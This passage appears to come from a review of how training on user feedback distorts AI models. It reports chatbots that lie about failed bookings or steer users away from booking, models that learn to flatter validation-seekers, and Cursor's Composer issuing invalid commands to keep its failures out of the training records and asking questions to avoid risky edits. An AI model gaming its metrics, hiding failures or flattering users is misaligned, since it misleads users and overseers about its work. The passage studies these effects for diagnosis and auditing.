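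The safeguards had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples to each round did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on safety tests, though, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognising.

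The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were susceptible, their scores were no different. This matters in practice because companies rely on fixed sets of questions to check new versions, as OpenAI did before the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025.

Meta has tested a milder form of this training on real users. Han and colleagues combined their heart-predicting reward model with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and trained three versions of Meta's chatbot with no weight, a small weight or a larger weight on hearts. Each version then answered at least a million messages from the public. The small weight increased the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase was from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,280.

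Average scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. The chatbot became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and tried to end conversations. In the reward model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The share of the chatbot's messages with "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% with the larger weight, and in some conversations it said goodbye on every turn.

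These changes were much less harmful than those in the simulations, perhaps because the other two reward models limited them. But Han and colleagues broke down the results by type of conversation rather than type of user, so their analysis could easily have missed worse behaviour toward a small group of users.

### Hidden goals lower the bar for everyone

The therapy chatbot could single out susceptible users because it had information about who they were. A company's chatbot often lacks that information when a conversation begins. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked what a model learns when some users want to hear that they did nothing wrong but don't say so.

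The researchers used RLVER, an existing system for training a chatbot to be empathetic. A language model, Qwen3.6, plays users who describe a personal problem, and the chatbot is rewarded according to the simulated user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. In the standard version, 24.6% of the users privately want validation, and the rest want something else, such as help in reflecting on what happened. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% of users wanting validation and kept the rest of the training the same.

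The test used 1,000 real posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in half of them. A reply counted as an endorsement if it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, graded every reply. On 132 replies where two human annotators agreed, the models' grades matched theirs at least 96% of the time.

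The trained model endorsed at-fault posters more often as the share of validation-seekers grew. For every 10-point increase in that share, the endorsement rate rose by about 3 percentage points as measured by Qwen3.6 and about 4 as measured by Gemma 4. When trained with no validation-seekers, the model endorsed at-fault posters about 34% of the time, the same as the original model.

### Criterion and discrimination

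A higher rate of endorsement could mean that the model had become worse at recognising fault, or that it recognised fault as well as before but needed less reason to take the poster's side. Zhang and colleagues used signal detection theory to distinguish between these possibilities.

The theory assumes that each post gives the model some impression of how innocent the poster is, and that the model endorses the poster if the impression exceeds a cut-off. Discrimination, *d*′, measures how far apart the impressions are for innocent and at-fault posters. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off, and a lower criterion means more endorsements of both groups. If *H* is the share of innocent posters the model endorses and *F* is the share of at-fault posters, then

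*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The original model endorsed 61% of innocent posters and 34% of those at fault. The *z* values are 0.28 and −0.41, so *d*′ is about 0.69 and *c* about 0.07.

When the share of validation-seekers rose by 50 points, *c* fell by 0.46 and *d*′ rose slightly, by 0.12, under Qwen3.6's grading. If the original model changed by those amounts, it would endorse about 79% of innocent posters and 49% of those at fault. Gemma 4's grades showed a larger fall in *c* and little change in *d*′. The *d*′ results indicate that the models could still tell the two groups apart, while the fall in *c* shows that they had become too willing to endorse both.

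A simple example shows why this can happen. Suppose the chatbot earns 40 points more by endorsing a validation-seeker than by criticising them. Other users prefer an honest answer, so endorsing them loses points, and the loss is greater when their fault is more obvious. If *s* is the share of validation-seekers and the chatbot can't tell who they are, endorsing an at-fault user pays on average when

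40*s* > (1 − *s*) × loss.

If 10% of users seek validation, endorsement produces a net gain when the loss from each of the other users is below 4.4 points. This limit rises to 13.3 points at 25% and 40 points at 50%. As the share of validation-seekers grows, the chatbot does best by endorsing users with increasingly obvious faults, regardless of what those users wanted to hear. It can still rank users by fault just as accurately and change only the cut-off for endorsement.

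This agrees with the Borda result, in which a reward model that isn't told who is judging averages over everyone. In RLVER, a classifier that tried to identify users' goals from their first messages had a balanced accuracy of only 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The chatbot also seldom criticised users during training, so it had few chances to learn when criticism would have earned a higher reward.

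Asking for honesty made little difference. Across the six models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by about 13 points when the prompt contained only the post, and by about 11 points when the poster also asked to be told if they were in the wrong. Such requests were a weak safeguard even before this training, since the original model hardly responded to them.

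Zhang and colleagues then told the chatbot each user's goal during training. The resulting models endorsed posters who said they wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not those posters were at fault. They endorsed other at-fault posters less often than the original model did, by 5 to 31 percentage points depending on the training run. Neither kind of training made endorsement a better guide to who was at fault. A company that lets its chatbot remember users' past conversations could therefore replace excessive endorsement of users in general with excessive endorsement of those who want validation.

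### How far the result extends

The researchers checked other possible explanations for the effect. Models trained with more validation-seekers moved further from the original model, but among models that had moved equally far, those trained with more validation-seekers still endorsed more at-fault posters. The effect also remained when Qwen3.6 rated each whole conversation without seeing the user's goal or emotion score. Among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, endorsement was then 13 points higher with 50% validation-seekers than with none, compared with 17 points higher under the original reward. These ratings were not fully independent of users' goals, because Qwen3.6 could still read the users' reactions.

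Three common benchmarks did not detect the change. The emotional validation test in the ELEPHANT benchmark counts a warm reply as validating even if the reply says the poster was at fault. SycophancyEval tests, among other things, whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, and the Qwen models' scores on it stayed within about 4 points of the original. Scores on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, varied between training runs but had no clear relation to the share of validation-seekers. A developer would have to test the model's replies to at-fault and innocent users separately to find the problem.

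Some publicly released models may have the same problem. Of six usable models that other groups had trained for empathy, five were more likely than the models they were built from to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. In one, Kardia-R1, the rate rose from 30% to 64%. But Zhang and colleagues had predicted that two specific models would show the effect, and only one clearly did. The released models also differ from their originals in many ways, so the comparison can't show that the mix of users caused the effect.

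The controlled experiments used one small model for most runs and one kind of simulated user. In a smaller test with a Llama model, endorsement rose by about 20 points when half the users wanted validation, but it also rose by 6 points in one run that had no such users. Real people wrote the Reddit posts, but the feedback used in training was all simulated. The effect will be smaller if real users who want validation reward agreement less than the simulated ones did.

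### Learning from the next message

Ratings and emotion scores reduce a user's reaction to a number. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) instead uses the user's entire next message. Its method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), relies on the fact that a model can often improve its answer after reading the user's reply.

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only one word. SDPO has the model read the objection and recalculate how probable each word of its original answer was. The training signal for a word is

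log(probability with the objection / probability without it).

If the objection reduces the probability of continuing after "YES" from 40% to 10%, the signal is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, and training makes the continuation less likely. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns little from it.

The researchers used SDPO to train Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 real WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. When the model was trained on the same number of randomly chosen conversations, the gains were about half as large, and its score on hard coding and mathematics questions fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

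Training a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, only to imitate the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of those answers came from older models, and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. SDPO raised the rate to 46.1% by using users' reactions to the same answers.

The gains were much larger when Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted a model to one simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, the judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's tastes reversed, the model quickly adapted to the new ones. This adaptability is useful for style, but the researchers warn that SDPO can't distinguish a legitimate preference from an attempt to steer the model toward harmful behaviour.

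### Sorting feedback by how widely it applies

SDPO also treats everything in a message as a guide to how the model should answer in future. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, first divide each message into separate points. Their method, SLIFT, has the model sort these points by their relation to the original request:

- A necessary fix is something every good answer to the request would have to satisfy, such as a correct fact or a length limit the user had set.
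- A conditional preference is something that only some good answers would have, such as an analogy with cooking.
- Everything else is content to ignore, such as a request for an unrelated poem.

SLIFT then trains two small sets of additional weights, called adapters, and leaves the original model unchanged. One adapter uses a version of SDPO to learn the necessary fixes, which become part of how the model normally answers. The other learns from the preferences. Given a request and the first adapter's answer, it either keeps the answer or suggests a change, which the model then uses to revise the answer once. This way, a user's preference for a cooking analogy need not affect answers about tax law.

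Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on simulated feedback from the MemoryBench benchmark and on 15,000 examples of real feedback from WildFB, which draws on WildChat. With simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score on new tasks from 49.2 to 55.9, while SDPO raised it only to 49.6. For a larger model, Ministral3-14B, SLIFT raised the score from 49.8 to 53.2 and SDPO lowered it to 48.7.

Real feedback also helped Ministral, raising its score for following instructions by 3.8 points, to 69.7%, and its AlpacaEval win rate by 2.5 points, to 66.4%. Its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning didn't change. On new requests from WildFB, its win rate against the logged answers improved by only about 1 point.

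The gain may be small partly because real users give less helpful feedback than simulated ones. Li and colleagues had another language model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, identified a problem, was specific and gave the model something to act on. The simulated feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks, and the real feedback did in 50.4%. Differences in the kinds of task explain little of this gap, since the figures were 96.7% and 54.0% after the researchers matched them. A developer who tests a method only on simulated users will probably overestimate how well it works with real users.

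The sorting contributed to the results. Ministral's score on MemoryBench fell from 53.2 to 51.3 when the researchers put each whole message into one category, and to 50.7 when the model sorted the points without seeing the original request. The second adapter also needed examples in which it should leave the answer alone. Without them, Ministral's score for following instructions dropped from 69.7% to 57.6%, presumably because the adapter made changes that broke the user's instructions.

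However, the model that SLIFT trains also does the sorting. If a user confidently "corrects" a true statement and the model accepts the correction, it can label the user's mistake as a necessary fix. Sorting also depends on what users write, so it can't recover goals they don't state or problems they don't notice.

### Thanks for a failed attempt

Politeness is a further difficulty, because people often thank an assistant that has failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a small model that was retrained every night on the day's apparent successes. Its main task was to find and buy products in a simulated online shop for simulated customers, who reacted in words. The model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, initially scored 13 out of 100. When it learned from purchases that had really met the customer's request, its score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed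 there.

In other runs, a separate model, which Kongsilp had trained mostly on real conversations, used the customers' reactions to classify attempts as successes or failures. It misclassified some polite farewells as approval, such as when a customer thanked the assistant for trying and said they would leave it for now. On the first night, three of the five assistants were trained on between one and three failed attempts misclassified this way. The next day, they had mostly stopped buying anything and scored between 0 and 3, and their scores never recovered.

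Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether the customer has given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier reader. It also missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances instead of 70%. With this reader, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by models that learned from true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single failure.

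By day 60, the four good models had fallen to between 9 and 22, although nearly all their training examples were real successes. Kongsilp attributes the decline to having too few examples, so a stricter filter can also do harm by removing too many. Over the first two weeks, errors in the examples mattered more than the number of examples. Across 97 runs, models with a larger share of failures among their examples had much lower final scores (rank correlation of −0.81). Larger models with more varied training data may be less fragile.

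The strict reader failed badly on a customer service test in which Gemini 3 Flash played the customers. The customers could see the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the assistant had changed their booking or order. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training had failed, and the model's performance collapsed. Bad examples were not the only problem, because training on true successes also lowered the overall score in this test. But no reader could have identified the failed attempts from the reactions of customers who didn't know about them, so the developer would have had to check the database.

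## Records of systems in use

Most of the users in those experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided how much the simulated users would enjoy flattery. Records of deployed products show how real people respond, but most of these records come from the companies that make the products. The companies choose what to publish and often change several things at once, so it can be hard to tell why a product got worse even when it clearly did.

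### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

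OpenAI knows what it changed and how it tested the result, so its account is good evidence on both. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response over the testers' concerns.

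OpenAI's explanation of the cause is less certain. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may have caused the problem in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably made the shift larger.

A reward can lose influence in this way even if the scores it gives stay the same. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply one point higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 20%, the honest reply scores 0.4 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favour flattery.

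Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the company's teams examined how they had made the GPT‑4o update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, also said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The flattering version differed from the restored version that replaced it in its system prompt as well as in the thumbs reward. Fortune (2025) describes a comparison of the two prompts by someone who posts under the name Pliny. The earlier prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the later one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Some of the flattery may therefore have come from the instructions rather than the training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last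 couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the restored version, from late March, among them.

To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would have to train a second copy of the April model without it and compare the two under the same system prompt. OpenAI has not published such a comparison. Based on the record, the thumbs data probably contributed, but the size of its effect is unknown.

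### Testing a model with the signal that trained it

OpenAI's live test was well designed in one respect, because it compared users of the new version with users of the old one. But it mostly measured users' approval, which the training had also rewarded, so a flattering model could do well in both training and the test.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users of the new version were also more likely to come back each day. Daily return is a separate measure from thumbs ratings, but flattery can raise it too. The best evidence that didn't depend on users' approval was a warning from OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, but accounts of that warning differ. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees told the journalists that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

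The complaints that followed the release came from OpenAI's most vocal users. They hated the model and the people who clicked thumbs-up liked it, but both groups were self-selected, so their feedback cannot be used to estimate what share of all users the model served badly. OpenAI could have learned more by having experts judge a random sample of conversations.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the live test looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. The sycophancy tests address the gap most directly. Volunteers may be less useful, because they are probably keener on AI than other users, and people who were keener on AI missed more errors in the experiment on greenhouse gas figures.

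In its first statement, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help reduce flattery that people soon tire of, but some people don't tire of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and described users who returned every day for hours. Return visits also remained a target. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT sent employees a link to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

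### Later disclosures by chatbot developers

Unlike the GPT-4o case, Meta's experiment with hearts had a control group. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to three versions, one of which got no reward for hearts. The reward therefore very likely caused the extra hearts and the repeated goodbyes. The 95% interval is about 19% to 37% for the larger increase in hearts and under 1% to 19% for the smaller one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though one person can send many.

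Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. But people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and return, so this doesn't show that training a model to get more hearts would make people return.

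The reward model also seemed to be a good test for new versions, because its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. However, none of those versions had been trained directly for hearts. Training a model on a score can raise the score in ways that did not occur in earlier versions, as happened with Meta's character chatbot when its win rate rose and engagement fell.

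A company can also find that a new model is more sycophantic than its predecessor and still release it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a test in which users ask a factual question and suggest a wrong answer. The sycophancy rate was 7% for Grok 4. For Grok 4.1, it was 19% when the model reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't. The company says that training against sycophancy reduced it, but gives no figure for Grok 4.1 without that training.

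xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that, over the same period, people preferred early builds to the previous model in 64.78% of blind comparisons on live traffic. A developer that looked only at this figure would have missed the rise in sycophancy. But the two results don't show that people preferred the new model because it agreed with them more, since its style and personality changed too. The results also can't be attributed to user ratings, because xAI used other AI models to score style and personality, and although it lists human feedback among its training methods, it doesn't separate the effects.

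OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a loop that didn't need user feedback. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other replies to the same task. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", so the word was almost 80 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

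The habit then spread to replies without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of goblins increased during training by nearly the same proportion as in Nerdy replies. Some of the model's replies became examples for later supervised training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. That model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but only after GPT-5.5 had started training.

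This resembles the error amplification in the hospital simulations, with a verbal habit in place of false alarms. The evidence for the original cause is stronger than in the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI compared rewards for replies to the same tasks and tracked the habit with and without the Nerdy instructions. The evidence for the loop itself is weaker, because OpenAI didn't report training a version without the recycled replies, and the habit might have spread almost as far without them. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but a subtler habit, such as a slight reluctance to disagree, could spread in the same way for much longer before anyone noticed.

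### Suggestions that programmers never see

Flattery may work less well on programmers than on people chatting about their lives, because programmers want code that works. But a coding assistant can improve its ratings by making fewer suggestions. Cursor's Tab model loses points when a programmer rejects a suggestion but not when it makes none, so it scores best by showing nothing when acceptance is unlikely. The version that Jackson and colleagues trained with this kind of score made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

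Together, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 200, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 202. Rejections would fall from 800 to 588, which is an improvement for people who find bad suggestions distracting.

The acceptance rate alone couldn't have shown this. If the new model had made only its 100 safest suggestions and programmers had accepted 90 of them, the rate would have been 90%, but programmers would have lost more than half of the suggestions they used to accept. Programmers can't reject a suggestion they never see, so withholding a useful one doesn't lower the acceptance rate.

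In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) measured this loss using two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft who used GitHub Copilot, an assistant similar to Tab. They trained a model to predict which suggestions the programmers would accept, then worked out what would have happened if Copilot had hidden the least promising ones. Because the programmers had seen them all, the researchers knew which accepted suggestions would have been hidden.

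In one version of the test, the filter hid 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. Of every 1,000 suggestions, the filter would hide 529, including 46 of the 225 that programmers had accepted, or about a fifth. The acceptance rate would still rise from 22.5% to 38% (179 of the remaining 471). Mozannar and colleagues report 45.6%, which they expect to be too high, because their formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.

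Once such a filter is in use, those 46 suggestions disappear from the records. The company could recover the information by showing programmers a small random sample of the suggestions the filter would hide. Cursor's training method does some of this automatically, because it lets the model behave partly at random and reinforces whatever earns a higher score. But as the model becomes more likely to stay silent in some situation, programmers have fewer chances to correct it there. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often programmers would have accepted the suggestions the new model withheld.

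Even if they did, acceptance isn't the same as value. Mozannar and colleagues compare the time a programmer needs with and without a suggestion. Showing one saves time on average only if the chance of acceptance is above

(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it).

Suppose suggestions appear instantly, and a long one takes 10 seconds to check and, if accepted, 20 to edit. If the code would take two minutes to write by hand, showing the suggestion saves time on average when its chance of acceptance is above 10%. For a short one that takes 2 seconds to check, needs no editing and would take 5 seconds to type, the chance has to be above 40%. A fixed threshold of 25%, as in Cursor's simplified example, would hide some long suggestions that save time and show some short ones that waste it. Cursor's actual score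 accounts for a suggestion's size, which should reduce this problem.

A programmer's state of mind is hard to measure, but it helps predict whether they will accept a code suggestion. In a smaller study of 21 programmers that Mozannar and colleagues draw on, a model predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time from the usual records. It was correct 84% of the time when also given what the programmer had been doing at that moment, such as thinking or looking something up. A rejection may therefore mean that the suggestion came at a bad time rather than that it was wrong.

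Ziegler (2022) found that Copilot users' sense of their own productivity correlated more closely with the acceptance rate than with measures of how long the accepted code lasted, which made acceptance seem a reasonable target. But a company that uses acceptance to choose between suggestions may end up with very short ones, because the first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 164 programming problems by cutting the correct solution off at every possible point and using their model to predict which version programmers would be most likely to accept. When the model was given at least one line of the solution, the version it ranked highest was in the shortest fifth of the possible lengths for over 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40.

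GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code, and reports that a later model increased these by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. But longer suggestions can also raise a score. An early version trained with reinforcement learning produced overlong completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

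Devin's *The Golden Metrics* proposes counting accepted characters per opportunity, where an opportunity is any action by the programmer that could have prompted a suggestion. The formula multiplies the acceptance rate by the share of opportunities on which the assistant tries to help, so staying silent lowers the score. This would reveal an assistant that made only its 100 safest suggestions, but not whether the programmer would have wanted help on the other occasions.

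### How Composer avoided bad scores

Cursor's larger model, Composer, found ways to avoid bad scores that its developers hadn't intended. In March 2026, Cursor described two such faults.

The first was issuing invalid commands on hard tasks. Because Cursor discarded those sessions, Composer could keep its own failures out of the training data. Suppose it attempts 800 ordinary tasks and succeeds at 90% of them, and 200 hard ones and succeeds at 30%. Its overall success rate is 78%. If it issues an invalid command on every hard task, it fails them all, and its true success rate drops to 72%. But the records now contain only the ordinary tasks, so its recorded success rate rises to 90%.

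These labels were missing not at random, as they are when users ignore a junk folder, but here the model caused the gap. Training also widened the gap, because invalid commands did not count as failures and each version learned to issue them instead of making attempts that could fail. Counting invalid commands as failures removed that incentive.

The second fault was harder to repair. Part of Composer's score depended on the quality of its edits, and Jackson and colleagues report that it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Tab's score of zero for showing nothing creates the same incentive, but Cursor wanted Tab to show nothing when it was unsure, whereas someone who asks Composer to fix a program usually wants it to try.

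Cursor couldn't penalise every question, because asking is the right response to an unclear request. It changed the scoring so that the rate of edits stabilised, but didn't publish the new formula.

In a live test, an improved version of Composer 1.5 produced edits that stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error or numbers of users. A model can also raise the share of its edits that last by avoiding difficult ones, so it would help to know how often each version made an edit.

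Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes such faults easier to find. In a simulation, a model that exploits the scoring gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each exploit "becomes a bug report". This is plausible, since a programmer who keeps getting questions instead of code will probably complain or leave. But Cursor says it caught the excess of questions by monitoring, and a new version can follow within five hours, which leaves little time for complaints to arrive.

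The argument also depends on users noticing the fault and disliking it. Jackson and colleagues say that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. The reward didn't capture this in the GPT-4o update, and users in the live test gave no warning because they liked the result. Users can also miss faults in code, such as a security hole that nobody discovers for months.

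### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

People can better correct a model when they can check its answer against other information. Workers at Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline had such information when a technical fault gave them wrong risk scores. Outside researchers described the episode, with the county's cooperation, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020).

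In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool marks the call for mandatory investigation, and the worker who takes it needs a supervisor's approval to turn it down. Because of the fault, the tool sometimes read existing records as zeros. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls on which workers had a choice.

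The workers took the tool into account. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the calls that it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards 71%. But they overrode it more often when it was wrong, investigating 66% of all the calls marked as mandatory and only 57% of those marked by mistake.

They were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. They investigated about the same share of the calls that should have been marked as mandatory whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. Except among the highest scores, they treated calls with inflated scores much like calls with correct ones.

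The investigations suggest that the workers were right to override the low scores. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low and to 15% of the others.

These results look much better than those from the experiments in which people accepted most of a model's suggestions, probably partly because the workers could hear the caller and look up the family's records, including the correct versions of entries that the tool had read as zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers hired later, who had never worked without a score, might not do as well. The type of fault also helped the workers, because they could find the correct information in a few clicks. If the tool had read the records correctly but drawn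 the wrong conclusion from them, workers might have found the mistake harder to see.

The study has no group of workers who handled the same calls without a score, so it can't show how far the wrong scores influenced them. Workers may have investigated some of the 57% only because of the score. The "correct" score was also only the model's intended prediction, which could be wrong. And a worker who turned down a wrongly marked call may have done so without noticing a mistake, since these calls were on average less serious than the correctly marked ones. An experiment that deliberately showed wrong scores would answer some of these questions, but it would put children at risk.

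De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the workers' decisions and didn't retrain the tool on them. If the county retrained it on those decisions, one kind of override would provide much more information than the other. When a worker investigates a call despite a low score, the investigation shows whether the family needed help, but when a worker turns down a call despite a high score, there is no investigation. The county may then never find out whether the worker or the score was right unless someone calls about the family again.

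## Comparisons with random samples in lending, hiring, courts and recommendation

Allegheny County could investigate a small random sample of the calls its hotline workers turn down to find out how often they are wrong to do so. Neither the workers' judgement nor the tool's score would affect which families were picked, so the share of them that needed help would be a fair estimate for all the calls turned down. But social workers would have to visit many families who didn't need them.

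The same approach works for any model trained on corrections. The company labels a random sample of cases, regardless of what the model or its users thought of them, and measures the selection bias as the difference between these labels and its existing ones. Unlike statistical adjustments, this method requires no assumption about who responds and why, only correct labels.

### A small audit

Suppose a company picks 1,000 of its model's cases at random, has people label them without seeing the model's answers, and finds that the model got 50 wrong. The estimated error rate is 5%. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points either way. That margin is practically the same whether the model handled 100,000 cases or 100 million.

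The company can then look up how many of the 50 errors its users had corrected. If they had corrected 10, users catch about 20% of errors, give or take 11 percentage points. Inverse propensity weighting requires this rate. The other 40 errors show what kinds of mistakes users miss.

An audit of this size has a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one case in 10,000. If the next version's error rate were 7%, a second audit of 1,000 cases would only just detect the change. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. A mail provider can use its labels better by sampling the junk folder more heavily than the inbox, then adjusting its estimates for the uneven sampling.

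At two minutes each, 1,000 labels take about 33 hours. Checking 1,000 pieces of code at an hour each takes about half a year of one person's working time. Labeling private messages also requires someone to read them, unless the provider asks the recipients to label them, as Hotmail did. But the burden is different when the company has to act to get the label, for example by lending money to someone it would normally refuse.

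### Songs and coats

Random ratings are easy to collect for music, because the worst outcome is that someone hears a song they dislike. A Yahoo dataset that Marlin and Zemel used in 2009 contains over 300,000 ratings of songs that 15,400 users had chosen, and 5,400 of those users also rated ten songs each that were picked at random. In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues trained models on the self-selected ratings and tested them on the random ones. They also had 290 crowd workers shop for a coat in a simulated online store. Each shopper then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones.

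The models used matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each item a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match. One version treated all ratings equally, and the other used inverse propensity weighting. The table shows their errors on the random items, which users rated from one to five.

| Items | Average error, unweighted | Average error, weighted | Mean squared error, unweighted | Mean squared error, weighted |
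|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | 1.154 | 0.810 | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coats | 0.920 | 0.860 | 1.202 | 1.093 |

Weighting reduced the average error by 30% for songs but only 7% for coats. One likely reason is that the weights for songs came partly from random ratings. The researchers needed to know how often people love a song picked at random to work out how much more likely people are to rate a song they love. They set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate this and tested on the rest. For coats, they estimated the weights from recorded facts such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour, which can't fully capture whether the shopper liked the coat.

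It is unclear how much bias remained after weighting, because Schnabel and colleagues did not train another model on an equal number of random ratings for comparison. Some of the remaining error must come from tastes that no model could predict. Later correction methods, including *StableDR*'s (2022), were tested on the same song and coat ratings, so the evidence is narrower than the number of methods suggests.

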